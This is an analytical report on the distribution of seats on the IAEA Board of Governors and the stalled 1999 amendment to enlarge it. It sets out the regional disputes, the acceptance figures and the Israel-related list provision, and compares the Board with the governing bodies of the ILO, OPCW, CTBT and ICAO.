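The United States, Canada and West Germany also thought the request came too soon. Canada's governor noted that membership had grown by only nine, or about 10%, since the last revision. This did not address the sponsors' claim that the distribution had been unfair since the conference approved it in 1970. He also said that the Board already had seats for more than half the members with permanent missions in Vienna. A government without diplomats in Vienna would struggle to do a governor's work, but a government with little prospect of a seat also has less reason to pay for a mission.

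The conference did not vote on the amendment. Yugoslavia drafted a compromise asking the Board to consider the matter further. According to the IAEA, the draft referred to "the under-representation" of Africa and MESA. The version the conference adopted, also published by the IAEA, used "representation" instead and so no longer stated that the two regions were under-represented.

In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request from five seats to two, one for each area, but still found no consensus. For the next decade the conference asked for more consultations almost every year. According to the IAEA, China, which held a designated seat, told the Board in 1987 that it backed the two areas' demands. But the United States and Canada had made clear by 1981 that they saw no need to enlarge the Board.

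### Whether a larger Board would work less well

Britain had warned in 1977 that a deliberative body becomes less efficient beyond a certain size, and that enlargements in other UN organizations had always gone further than originally proposed. It also argued that if many states wanted to serve, the sponsors' plan to let elected members serve consecutive terms was contradictory.

Nigeria answered that a Board of 39 would still be smaller than the governing bodies of the UN's food agency (42 members), UNESCO (48) and the International Labour Organisation (56). Egypt said that the Board had been enlarged several times and was working better than ever. Yugoslavia's governor said that a Board made up only of states with nuclear weapons would be very efficient, but that nobody should want that kind of efficiency.

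The fullest statement of the case against enlargement came in 1987, when a working group was considering a Board of 44. An American participant submitted a paper, which appears in the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole*, listing the likely costs:

- The chairman would have to consult more governments before each meeting.
- More members could delay or prevent consensus, so the Board would settle more disputes by voting.
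- The Board would become more like a legislature and weaken the General Conference.
- Large political groups would negotiate on behalf of individual governments.
- Meetings would cost more, last longer and be harder to schedule.

Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden argued in a written reply that the Board was more than an executive committee because it chooses some of its own members, appoints the Director General and reports violations to the Security Council. They said a body with such powers should reflect the interests of the whole membership. They also expected enlargement to make consensus easier, because more governments would work out their differences in Board meetings instead of in lengthy consultations outside them.

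The American worries about scheduling and consultation are plausible, but the paper overstated the added burden on the chairman. It put the increase from nine more members at almost a third, when nine added to 35 is 26%. Neither side's paper tested its predictions against the expansion of 1973, when the Board grew by 36%, from 25 to 34. The concern about voting is also somewhat weaker now that the Board of 35 settles its most serious disputes over Iran by vote. Those divisions come from the governments' policies and would probably exist on a Board of any size.

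The five European governments had an interest of their own. Their plan would have given Africa an average of 2⅔ more seats and MESA 1⅓ more, but it would also have raised Western Europe's designated seats from four to seven. On the membership figures that Argentina gave the same working group, the effect would have been as follows:

| Area | Members in 1987 | Seats at the time | Share of members | Seats on a Board of 44 | Share of members |
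|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 27 | 5⅓ | 20% | 8 | 30% |
| Middle East and South Asia | 15 | 3⅔ | 24% | 5 | 33% |
| Western Europe | 23 | 8 | 35% | 11 | 48% |

Africa would have been better off than before, but the gap between it and Western Europe would have widened from 15 percentage points to 18.

Efficiency was a reason to keep the Board small, but supporters of this argument seldom acknowledged that a small Board could still share its seats fairly. In 1982 Nigeria suggested that the conference redistribute the existing seats, although in 1977 it had dismissed the idea because no area would give up a seat. Governments that opposed both enlargement and redistribution were in effect defending the 1970 distribution.

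The 1987 working group made no recommendation. A second group, in 1988, led to one practical change: the Board opened its committees on technical assistance and the budget to states not on the Board. The change required no amendment, and it let those states take part in the preparatory work but not vote on the Board's decisions.

### A privileged class of members

The complaint about privilege concerns the status of the designated members, and more seats for Africa would not resolve it. During the drafting of the Statute in March 1956, India's delegate said that "a few of the industrially advanced countries" were likely to dominate the Board, and that the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Yet India also proposed the designation formula, which gave it a seat. India objected to control by a few industrialized countries, but not to reserved seats, provided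 that other regions had some of them.

Other governments objected to the principle of designation. In the 1978 debate, one speaker for the African and Middle Eastern amendment said that designation in practice only gave certain members permanent seats, "which meant over-representation", according to the IAEA. He called the principle dubious but did not ask the conference to abandon it. The Philippines went further in 1988, rejecting any division of members into classes and attributing the division to the small group that had negotiated the Statute.

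The bar on re-election applies only to elected members, which sharpens the difference in status between them and designated members. Nigeria said in 1977 that the only comparable rule in the UN system was the Security Council's, and the five sponsors wanted to delete the bar. The United States replied that the bar spread participation more widely and that without it a few states might represent their areas indefinitely.

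The American reply is convincing on this point. Africa had four fixed seats for two dozen non-designated states. If its largest states could have held those seats without a break, the smaller ones might never have served. Deleting the bar on consecutive terms would have brought some elected states closer to designated status and left the others in their area with less chance of a seat.

Iran has pressed the broader complaint since 2015, under an agenda item on the agency's decision-making that dates from 2012 at the latest, as the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2012) shows. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fifth Meeting* (2015), its delegate argued that:

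1. all members are sovereign equals and should take part directly in fundamental decisions
2. the Board settles most questions before they reach the General Conference, the only body on which all members sit
3. certain technologically advanced states enjoy "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of the Board
4. every member should therefore have the chance to win a seat by regional election, and a working group should review the balance between the two bodies

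Iran had a clear interest in weakening the Board, which had been investigating its nuclear programme for more than a decade, but the argument does not depend on that interest. Cuba and Algeria supported a review, and Algeria added that members could start by accepting the 1999 amendment.

France replied that the agency was "far from being at the bottom of the class" among international organizations, and that states outside the Board could already address its meetings. Germany wanted members to carry out agreed reforms before discussing new ones. At later sessions, Mayhew reports, Britain called the Board "the Agency's highest policy-making body", and the United States defended the 1999 resolution as the proper way to change the Board's composition.

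Neither of the last two replies answers the objection. If the Board is the highest policy-making body, as Britain described it, its membership matters even more. That description is also hard to reconcile with the American paper of 1987, which defended a small Board on the ground that it was only an executive committee. The 1999 amendment would enlarge the privileged group, raising the number of designated seats from 13 to 18 and their share of the Board from 37% to 42%.

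Iran accurately describes the designated seats as permanent, since most go to the same states every year. "Self-perpetuating" is less accurate, because the designated members lost their majority on the Board in 1973, and the Board showed that it can take a seat away when it replaced South Africa with Egypt in 1977. The privilege lasts partly because the elected members, including those from Africa and the Middle East, keep renewing it.

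If every seat were filled by regional election, Canada and the United States would lose very little, because they are the only states in their area. Britain and France would have to compete with more than twenty other West European states, and China would need the support of a group that includes Japan and South Korea. Whether regional elections would be fairer depends on the older question of whether the leading states would support an agency that did not guarantee them a voice.

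In 1970, Lebanon and Egypt suggested a compromise that would have kept guaranteed places for every area while limiting Western Europe's share. The outgoing Board would still have chosen ten members each year, but the Statute would have required two from North America, two from Western Europe and one from each of the other areas. The proposal attracted little attention.

### A shrinking share of the membership

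In 1983 Egypt told the Board that 23 of the Agency's 60 members had once had seats on it, then 25 of 75 and then 34 of 103. The table adds two later years. Its last column shows the number of elected seats for every hundred states that were not designated members.

| Year | Members | Seats on the Board | Share of members on the Board | Elected seats per 100 other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% | 21 |
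| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% | 19 |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% | 24 |
| 1987 | 113 | 35 | 31% | 22 |
| 2026 | 181 | 35 | 19% | 13 |

(Pakistan counted 54 members in 1957, which would make the first share 43%. New members were still joining that autumn, so the total depends on the date.)

This complaint was the weakest of the three when Egypt made it. Almost all of the decline had happened by 1963, and the Board had covered about a third of the membership ever since. The 1973 amendment had improved the position of states without a designated seat by adding ten elected seats and removing a designated one. The Soviet Union could reasonably say in 1977 that a third was a good proportion.

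The complaint is much stronger now. Since 1987 the agency has gained 68 members, including new states that emerged from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, but the Board has not grown. If all states without designated seats took equal turns, each could have expected election about once every eight years in 1973, compared with about once every fifteen years now.

A fall in the percentage of member states on the Board is not unfair in itself. The UN Security Council seats 15 of the UN's 193 members, and an executive body that always grew in step with its membership would eventually become a second assembly. But only the non-designated members wait longer for a seat, because the designated members still have thirteen seats and can serve every year.

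The shortage of Board seats affects Africa most. The continent now has roughly 50 IAEA members, twice as many as in 1977, but still averages 5⅓ seats. Its seats equal about 11% of its membership, down from 21% when its governments first called the distribution discriminatory. If African states took equal turns, one without the designated seat would be elected about once every 23 years, compared with once every 11 years in 1977.

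The Board would need about 60 seats to include the same proportion of member states as it did in 1973. No government proposed a Board that large in the negotiations of the 1970s and 1980s. The 1999 amendment, which provides for 43 seats, would raise the proportion from 19% to 24%.

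## The 1999 amendment and why it is not in force

On 1 October 1999, the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 members, 22 years after African and Middle Eastern states began campaigning for more seats. The amendment is not in force because only 70 of the 121 member states needed have accepted it. Members must also agree on a list that assigns every state to an area before it can take effect.

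### What would change

The amendment would raise the number of designated seats from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25. The approved text, in the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999), also fixes how many designated seats each area gets. Three of the elected seats would float. Western Europe, Eastern Europe and the Middle East and South Asia (MESA) would share two of them, and Latin America and Eastern Europe would share the third. The table divides each floating seat equally among the areas that share it.

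| Area | Designated: now | Designated: after | Elected: now | Elected: after | Total: now | Total: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4⅙ | 4 | 6⅙ | +2⅙ |
| Middle East and South Asia | 1 | 2 | 2⅔ | 3⅔ | 3⅔ | 5⅔ | +2 |
| Africa | 1 | 2 | 4⅓ | 5 | 5⅓ | 7 | +1⅔ |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4⅔ | 8 | 8⅔ | +⅔ |
| Far East | 2 | 3 | 1⅓ | 1 | 3⅓ | 4 | +⅔ |
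| Latin America | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4½ | 6 | 6½ | +½ |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 1 | 1⅔ | 2 | 2⅔ | 3 | +⅓ |
| North America | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 35 | 43 | +8 |

Eastern Europe would gain the most, although African and Middle Eastern governments had done most of the campaigning. Its membership had grown from 11 states in 1977 to 21 in 1999, partly because the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had broken up, but it still had only four seats. Africa and MESA together would get 3⅔ of the eight new seats. If African states took equal turns, a state without a designated seat would be elected about once every 19 years instead of every 23.

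Under the amendment, Latin America and the Far East would have more seats in total but fewer elected ones. Kazakhstan, the Far East group's newest member, could wait longer for a seat. If South Korea took the third designated seat every year, the five other states that now share the group's elected seats would have only one between them, and each would serve once every ten years instead of once every nine.

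The Board would also compare states only with others in their own area, instead of picking the ten most advanced states worldwide. South Korea would need to rank third in the Far East rather than among the top ten in the world. Ukraine could hold a designated seat alongside Russia, and Argentina and Brazil could both hold one every year instead of alternating. The second seat for the Middle East and South Asia would probably go to Pakistan or the United Arab Emirates.

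The approved text still calls the designated states "the eighteen members most advanced" in nuclear technology, which is inaccurate because each region has a fixed quota. The fifth most advanced state in Western Europe would not be designated even if it were well ahead of the second most advanced in Africa.

### The package of 1997 and the text of 1998

By 1997 governments were holding separate talks on the Board's size, the criteria for designation and the list of areas. According to Mayhew, the chairman, Peter Walker, found that the three issues had become entangled and combined them in one package, which would take effect only as a whole.

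The package amounted to a trade between African and Middle Eastern governments, which wanted seats, and the European Union, which wanted a guarantee that every member would belong to an area. The EU saw "no compelling reason" to enlarge the Board but was prepared to accept some new seats in return. Egypt resented the link. In September 1999 its governor said that the composition of the groups had not been part of the original question and had been "forced upon the Board comparatively recently", according to the IAEA's published draft record. The criteria, which were only guidelines, were less contentious.

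Canada's proposal, the part of the package that dealt with seats, would have added four designated seats and a net two elected ones, bringing the Board to 41 members. Sudan submitted a rival text for the African Group in June 1997 and revised it within weeks, and Morocco submitted a third proposal. That autumn the General Conference welcomed all three proposals without choosing one.

In June 1998 Japan proposed a text that became the basis for the final amendment. It also provided for 41 members, but it left the list of areas for later. Canada had attached a list to its amendment, so a government could not vote for the seats without also voting for the list. Under Japan's text, states could start accepting the amendment at once, but the new seats would not exist until the Board and the General Conference had each adopted a list by a two-thirds majority. This made the amendment easier to approve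 but postponed the hardest part of the negotiation.

The General Conference was not ready to approve Japan's text in 1998. It sent the question back to the Board and urged it to "redouble its efforts".

### Six, seven or eight extra seats

When the Board met in September 1999, the groups still disagreed about how far to enlarge it:

- The European Union would accept six more seats at most.
- The African Group and the Arab ambassadors wanted at least seven.
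- The MESA group wanted eight, and the South East Asian states in ASEAN also supported eight.
- The Latin American group named no figure but would not accept a smaller share of the Board for its region.

The United States was willing to consider eight seats as part of a specific proposal, but would not endorse the number in the abstract.

The difference between six and eight was small for the areas that cared most. The version that passed gave Africa and MESA each a third of a seat more than Japan's text would have. It also gave Africa a second designated seat every year, whereas Japan's text would have given it one, plus an average of two-thirds of a floating seat.

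By 24 September the Board was close to agreeing on eight but still disagreed on how to divide the fractions, mainly between Latin America and Eastern Europe. Pakistan's draft gave Latin America an average of 6⅔ seats and Eastern Europe 6. Slovakia's gave each of them 6⅓. Morocco proposed 6½ and 6⅙, halfway between the two drafts. South Africa's governor said it would be a pity to get bogged down over "one sixth of a seat", according to the IAEA's published record. Australia's governor replied that no group was offering to give up its sixth.

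The Latin American group complained that Morocco had not consulted it. That evening the Director General suggested recording an initial agreement on Morocco's draft, but the group refused. The Board therefore sent four drafts to the General Conference, which adopted Morocco's numbers a week later.

### Israel and paragraph K

The dispute over the list of areas was mainly about whether to place Israel in the MESA group. Kuwait wrote to the Board's chairman twice in July 1998 on behalf of the agency's Arab members. In the first letter it called Japan's text a good basis for negotiation, but asked for seven extra seats, a right for each area to decide who could join it, and separate treatment of the list. In the second it said the Arab states could accept any solution that did not place Israel in MESA before "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace in the Middle East". Kuwait added that this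 reservation should not hold up the rest of the amendment.

In May 1999 the next chairman, Miroslav Gregorič of Slovenia, proposed raising the majority needed for the list from two-thirds to 90%, in both the Board and the General Conference. He also dropped a clause in Japan's text that barred moving a state to another area without its consent. By late June he had added a different safeguard, requiring consensus within every area affected by a later change to the list. Slovenia formally proposed these changes on 25 June, and they became paragraph K of the amended Article VI.

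The 90% majority requirement meant that a small group of governments could block any list it disliked. In a note that the IAEA circulated to members, Gregorič estimated that four votes would be enough on the Board and about ten at the General Conference.

The Arab ambassadors called his proposal the best so far, though two expressed reservations. Israel preferred Japan's original wording but accepted the new wording in what it described as a spirit of cooperation. The consensus rule also gave Israel some protection, because a group that had admitted Israel could not later remove it without Israel's agreement.

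Syria objected that a 90% majority had no precedent in international forums, and asked for a statement that each group was primarily responsible for its own composition. Iraq wanted every member of an area to approve that area's list. The MESA group accepted paragraph K despite reservations from Iran, Iraq and Syria. It also sought an assurance that Israel would join only after a successful peace process, but the approved text does not include one.

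Some governments wanted a place for every member, including Israel, while others opposed placing Israel in MESA. Both groups could vote for the amendment because paragraph K required a list to be drawn up but gave the opponents a means to block it.

### Two conditions for entry into force

Under the ordinary rule in Article XVIII.C of the Statute, once the General Conference approves an amendment, two-thirds of all members must accept it through their own constitutional procedures, which often involve a vote in parliament. It then binds every member, including those that have not accepted it. No state has a veto, whereas all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify an amendment to the UN Charter.

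Paragraph K adds the list of areas. Ninety per cent of the members present and voting must support it in each body, so opponents can block it with anything over a tenth of the votes:

| Votes cast | Votes needed to block the list |
|---|---|
| 35 (the whole Board) | 4 |
| 29 (the Board with six abstentions) | 3 |
| 95 (the General Conference with many states absent or abstaining) | 10 |
| 181 (the whole General Conference) | 19 |

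Gregorič's estimates therefore apply to a full Board and a General Conference at which 90 to 99 states vote. Few decisions on a divisive subject would win the required majority. The Board's resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 passed by 23 votes to 3, or 88% of the votes cast. The General Conference's 2023 resolution on states without an area passed by 99 votes to 2, but if the 16 states that abstained had voted against it, support would have fallen to 85%. A list with a named place for Israel would divide members more sharply than that resolution did.

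Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia sit on the Board in 2026–27. If all three voted against a list, they would need one more opposing vote to block it when all 35 members voted. If at least six members abstained, their three votes would be enough.

Members could adopt the list before or after the acceptances arrive, but they have not done so. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft existed. Some replied that the existence of a draft would be too politically sensitive, while others said there were several drafts.

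### How far acceptance has progressed

In June 2025 the amendment had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists two more, from Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, bringing the total to 70.

The number required depends on the agency's membership. It is 121 with 181 members, and will soon rise to 122 when Timor-Leste joins. The General Conference approved Timor-Leste's application on 14 September 2026, according to *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 华声在线, but Timor-Leste still has to deposit its acceptance of the Statute.

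The table shows progress since 2007. Mayhew gives the number required in that year, and the acceptances for 2007 were counted from the dates in the 2025 list. The next two rows come from IAEA (2019) and IAEA (2021).

| Date | Acceptances | Required | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 47 | 96 | 49 |
| July 2019 | 62 | 114 | 52 |
| June 2021 | 62 | 116 | 54 |
| June 2025 | 68 | 120 | 52 |
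| Late 2026 | 70 | 121 | 51 |

In the nineteen years since 2007, the amendment has gained 23 acceptances, but the number required has risen by 25, so it is now slightly further from entering into force.

By the end of 2004, 41 states had accepted the amendment. Only 29 more have done so in the 22 years since, about 1.3 a year, and none did in 2015, 2016, 2017, 2020 or 2021. Mayhew's average of fewer than two acceptances a year is correct for the past two decades but not for the earlier years.

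Earlier amendments to Article VI entered into force much faster. The one approved in 1961 took about sixteen months, the one approved in 1970 took two years and eight months, and the one approved in 1984 took five years and three months. The 1999 amendment is still not in force after more than 27 years. Its 70 acceptances would have been enough in 1973, when the agency had 103 members and an amendment needed 69.

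### Why so few states have accepted it

The IAEA points out in a leaflet for governments that the number of acceptances required keeps rising as states join. This has made it harder for the amendment to enter into force, but the amendment would be short of acceptances even without the increase. The agency had 128 members in September 1999, according to the Board's tables. Two-thirds of that is 86, and the amendment is still 16 acceptances short of that number. The requirement also cannot rise much further, because nearly every state already belongs to the agency. If all 193 UN members and the Holy See belonged, the requirement would be 130.

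Another possible explanation is that designated states see little to gain from sharing the Board with more members. The record gives this only limited support. Of the thirteen states designated for 2025–26, eight have accepted:

| Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa, the United Kingdom | Australia, China, India, Russia, the United States |

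Sixty-two percent of the designated states have accepted the amendment, compared with 37% of the other members. If the remaining five designated states accepted it, the total number of acceptances would rise only to 75.

Three of the five, China, India and Russia, may have a more specific reason to hold back, which is to avoid helping a neighbour or rival into a designated seat. They are in areas that would gain one, and leading candidates for those seats are South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine, which all accepted the amendment early, between February 2000 and February 2003. But Brazil, Japan and South Africa accepted the amendment even though their areas would also gain a designated seat.

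The United States has no such neighbour. As depositary of the Statute, it receives other states' acceptances of the amendment. It has not accepted the amendment itself, although its delegates have defended it. Its acceptance would be only one of the 51 still needed, but it might encourage other states to accept.

European states, including Cyprus and Turkey, account for 41 of the 70 acceptances. All 27 members of the European Union have accepted, although the Union had seen no need for a larger Board. Only ten of the roughly 50 African members have accepted, and in the MESA group only Afghanistan and Pakistan have. The states that have not accepted include Sudan, which tabled the African text in 1997; Kuwait, which negotiated for the Arab states; and Egypt and India, which wrote to the chairman on behalf of the African and MESA groups in 1999.

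If every remaining member of the Africa and MESA groups accepted, the total would reach about 125, enough to meet the first condition without further acceptances from any other area.

For the Arab states in MESA, the list of areas is the most likely obstacle. None of them has accepted the amendment, though Israel did in 2014. The four Arab states that have accepted it (Algeria, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia) all belong to the African group, which a decision on Israel would not affect. An Arab state in MESA could accept the amendment and still vote against a list that placed Israel in its group, but if only the list were missing, that state would be openly blocking eight new seats, including two for its own area. It avoids that choice as long as the amendment lacks enough acceptances.

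Most governments south of the Sahara have not accepted the amendment, probably because acceptance takes work and would bring little benefit. A government has to find time for it in parliament, and the amendment will take effect only if about fifty other states also accept it and the list then wins 90% support. Even then, the country's turn on the Board would come only about four years sooner. The list cannot explain why these governments have not accepted, because the African group already admits every member in the region.

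The states without an area have been similarly slow to accept the amendment, although it would guarantee each of them a place on the list. Of the 17 that Kazakhstan counted in 2023, only Israel, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan have accepted it. Most of the others are small states with few diplomats to spare for the agency.

Indifference is a less convincing explanation for Australia, which did act on another amendment to the Statute. In October 2014 it accepted an amendment that would allow the agency to adopt two-year budgets, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute*, but it did not accept the one on the Board. In 1999 Australia had complained that the drafts overlooked South East Asia and the Pacific, which gains only a third of a seat, so it may have seen no reason to support the final amendment.

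To speed up acceptance, the Director General raises the amendment in meetings with governments, and the agency's lawyers help states with the legislation they need. These efforts may be having some effect. Eight states have accepted the amendment since the start of 2022, including four in sub-Saharan Africa: Burkina Faso, Namibia, Niger and Senegal.

### Finishing the amendment or replacing it

Governments that want to bring the amendment into force argue that states have already agreed to it and should carry it out. According to the IAEA, its Director General described the amendment to foreign ministers in 2005 as a "carefully crafted and long sought solution". The same year, South Korea warned that states "should not conduct themselves indefinitely as though there were no agreement". Most states without an area, and the Group of Friends that supports them, also want the amendment to enter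 into force. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2025) reports that supporters held events on the amendment at the 2024 and 2025 General Conferences.

Others consider the amendment outdated. Iran wants to rethink the whole structure of the Board. Mayhew found that some critics object that a distribution of seats negotiated in the 1990s no longer reflects the agency's membership.

The figures support that objection. The table compares the 1999 Board, the present Board and the Board the amendment would create, using today's membership for the last two.

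| | Board of 35 in 1999 | Board of 35 now | Board of 43 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats as a share of all members | 27% | 19% | 24% |
| Africa's seats as a share of African members | 19% | 11% | 14% |

The amendment would therefore leave the Board less representative than it was when members decided to enlarge it. But this is a better argument for adding more seats later than for rejecting the eight it would add, because every area except North America would gain seats and none would lose any.

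Negotiators would also have to agree on a replacement text and win two-thirds of the votes for it at the General Conference, and the 70 acceptances already deposited would not count towards it. The last negotiation took 22 years. Governments that have not found time to accept the 1999 amendment may be no quicker to accept a new one.

The best reason to replace the amendment is that only a new text could remove paragraph K. Members could then enlarge the Board without first deciding which regional group Israel belongs to. But they would also lose the deal that won European support in 1999, so the European Union might ask for something else in return.

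Bringing the present amendment into force would be slow too. At the average pace since 2022, it would not reach 121 acceptances until the late 2050s, and members would still have to adopt the list.

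## How other organizations identify their leading states

Several other organizations reserve places on their governing bodies for the states that matter most in their field. The oldest such rule, at the International Labour Organization (ILO), dates from 1919. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the treaties that ban chemical weapons and nuclear tests have similar rules. The rules differ in who picks the leading states, what evidence they use, how often they choose, and what a state can do if it is not chosen.

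### The ILO's states of chief industrial importance

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets labour standards. Governments, employers and workers share seats on its executive, the Governing Body. The 1919 peace treaty that founded the ILO reserved eight of the twelve government seats for "the Members of the chief industrial importance". The treaty did not define the phrase, and it left any question about which states qualified to the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN (*Chapter I.—Organisation*, Office of the Historian, US State Department).

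The organizers of the ILO's first conference drew up their own list: Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. India, which was under British rule but was a founding member in its own right, protested at being left out and appealed to the League of Nations.

The organizers compared countries by industrial population, horsepower, railways, merchant shipping and similar measures, partly as totals and partly relative to population or area. India wanted to use totals, because it had a very large workforce and one of the world's longest railway networks. Its population was about eighty times Switzerland's, so it looked barely industrialized on any measure per head.

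The League's Council let the first Governing Body finish its three-year term. In September 1922, working from similar statistics, it chose Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy and Japan. Switzerland lost its place, and so did the United States, which had not joined the ILO.

The wording favoured India's argument. A country can be important to world industry without being highly industrialized, so "importance" is better judged by the total size of a country's industry. The IAEA's phrase, "most advanced", supports India's argument less because it suggests a level of skill more than a quantity of output.

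The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), since amended several times, now gives ten of the 28 government seats to states of chief industrial importance. That is 36%, almost the same share as the IAEA's designated members have. The other governments elect the remaining 18. The ten have no vote in that election, whereas the IAEA's designated members do vote for its elected seats.

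The ILO's Governing Body now decides which states qualify, after a required review by an impartial committee. A state that disagrees can appeal to the ILO's yearly conference of all members, but the decision stands until the conference rules. Article VI of the IAEA Statute doesn't provide for a committee or an appeal.

The weak point of the International Labour Organization's system is that the Governing Body very rarely reviews which ten states are "of chief industrial importance". It makes this determination "as occasion requires", and the list has not changed since the 1980s. The ten are Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea is not on the list, although it now ranks about sixth in the world in manufacturing output.

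That may soon change. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) records that in March–April 2026 the Governing Body agreed to make a new determination. It asked the Director-General to propose a committee of experts and scheduled the decision for November 2026. The question had come up a year earlier in a debate on "democratization" of the ILO's governance.

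Some ILO members want to abolish the ten seats. An amendment that the ILO adopted in 1986 would do so, doubling the government seats to 56 and sharing them among four regions according to the number of states, population and economic activity. It needs 125 ratifications, including five from the ten states themselves, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland backs reform of International Labour Organisation’s governing body*. Any six of the ten can therefore block the amendment by not ratifying it.

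This protection is older than the amendment. An earlier text, held in the National Library of New Zealand, required five of the eight such members at the time to consent to any change to the constitution.

The International Labour Organization's 1986 amendment cannot take effect unless at least five of the organization's ten "states of chief industrial importance" ratify it. For many years India and Italy were the only two of the ten to do so, and the amendment was still not in force in spring 2026. The IAEA's designated states have no such veto over its 1999 amendment.

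### Chemical industry as a test within each region

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, so states with large chemical industries bear much of the burden of inspection. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives these states a set number of seats in each region on the 41-member Executive Council.

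| Region | Seats | For the most significant chemical industries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Asia | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Western European and other states | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 41 | 16 | 39% |

The states in each region choose their candidates, and the conference of all members elects them for two years. Because the numbers are fixed, the Council, unlike the IAEA's Board, cannot grow or shrink when one country overtakes another.

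The evidence is "internationally reported and published data", which outsiders can check. But the convention does not specify whether to measure sales, output, jobs or the number of plants open to inspection, and these could produce different rankings. The states with the largest industries get the seats only "as a rule", and the region must also take "other regional factors" into account.

In practice, the states with the largest industries usually have seats. The OPCW's *Executive Council* lists the members for 2024–25 but not the kind of seat each held. Exactly five states in the Western group had terms ending in 2025 (Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States), as did exactly three in the Latin American group (Argentina, Brazil and Mexico). These counts match the number of industry seats in each group, so these states probably held them.

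Eastern Europe is the exception, because Russia has by far the largest chemical industry in the region but is missing from the list. In November 2023 the region put forward more candidates than it had seats, and the conference elected Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine over Russia. The words "as a rule" allowed members to do this despite the published data. A majority that objected to a government's conduct could pass over the region's technical leader, as the IAEA's Board did in 1977 when it replaced South Africa with Egypt.

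Unlike the IAEA Statute, the convention also gives every member the right to serve on the Council by rotation, but the practical difference is small. Of the 193 members, 177 would compete for the 25 seats outside the industry quota, an average of 12½ of which open each year. If they took equal turns, each would serve about once every fourteen years, compared with once every fifteen years at the IAEA.

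Reform could become easier once members have carried out the articles on destroying chemical weapons and the plants that made them. A majority of the Council can then ask the conference to review the Council's composition in light of changes in industry and other factors. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023, but states could argue that the condition is not yet met because of undeclared weapons in Syria.

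### Nuclear capability and monitoring in the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and it still lacks nine of those ratifications, including those of China, Russia and the United States. Its 51-member Executive Council has therefore not yet been formed, but the rule for filling it is the most detailed of the four.

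At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities. The last column shows this minimum, rounded up to a whole number.

| Region | Seats | Minimum based on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 7 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | 3 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | 4 |
| South East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | 3 |
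| Total | 51 | 20 |

The region must consider "nuclear capabilities relevant to the Treaty as determined by international data", along with political and security interests. It also uses any or all of three indicators:

- the number of stations it hosts in the treaty's monitoring network, which detects explosions
- its expertise and experience in monitoring technology
- its contribution to the organization's budget

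Each region decides the order of priority among the three indicators, so the negotiators did not have to agree on weights, which the IAEA's expert group had failed to do. The drawback is that a region can decide which states it wants and then choose the order that favours them. The indicators are still more useful than a reference to capability alone, because two of them, hosting stations and paying dues, reward what a state does for the organization. Denmark and Iran had failed to get a similar test into the IAEA Statute in 1956.

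In each region, one seat goes to the state that has waited longest since it last served or joined, with ties broken in English alphabetical order. This guarantees small states a turn as well, because the seat does not depend on a campaign or ranking.

The treaty also assigns each state to a region in advance. *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a list meant to cover every generally recognized state, including those that took no part in the negotiations. The list places both Israel and Kazakhstan in the Middle East and South Asia. Unlike the IAEA, which has members that belong to no area, the treaty leaves no state without a region.

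Iran objected to Israel's place on the list in 1996, but the list went into the treaty anyway. According to the treaty text on the FAS site, the conference of members can add a state by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus, but any other change requires consensus. Israel could therefore block an attempt by its neighbours to move it to another region.

The IAEA already had its Board and seats when governments tried to agree on a list, so those that objected to Israel's place on it could hold out without losing anything they had. By contrast, governments that wanted the CTBT's test ban had to accept its list too, because the list was part of the treaty.

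The arrangement is untested because the treaty cannot enter into force until both Iran and Israel ratify it, and neither has. Each region would choose its own candidates, so hostile neighbours could still pass over a listed state for most seats. The seat for the state that has waited longest would make it harder to exclude a state indefinitely, but the conference would still have to elect that state.

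### Election by all members at ICAO

ICAO sets safety and technical standards for international aviation. Its members elect the Council every three years, in three parts:

1. states "of chief importance in air transport"
2. other states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, such as air traffic control
3. other states whose presence ensures that all the major regions have a voice

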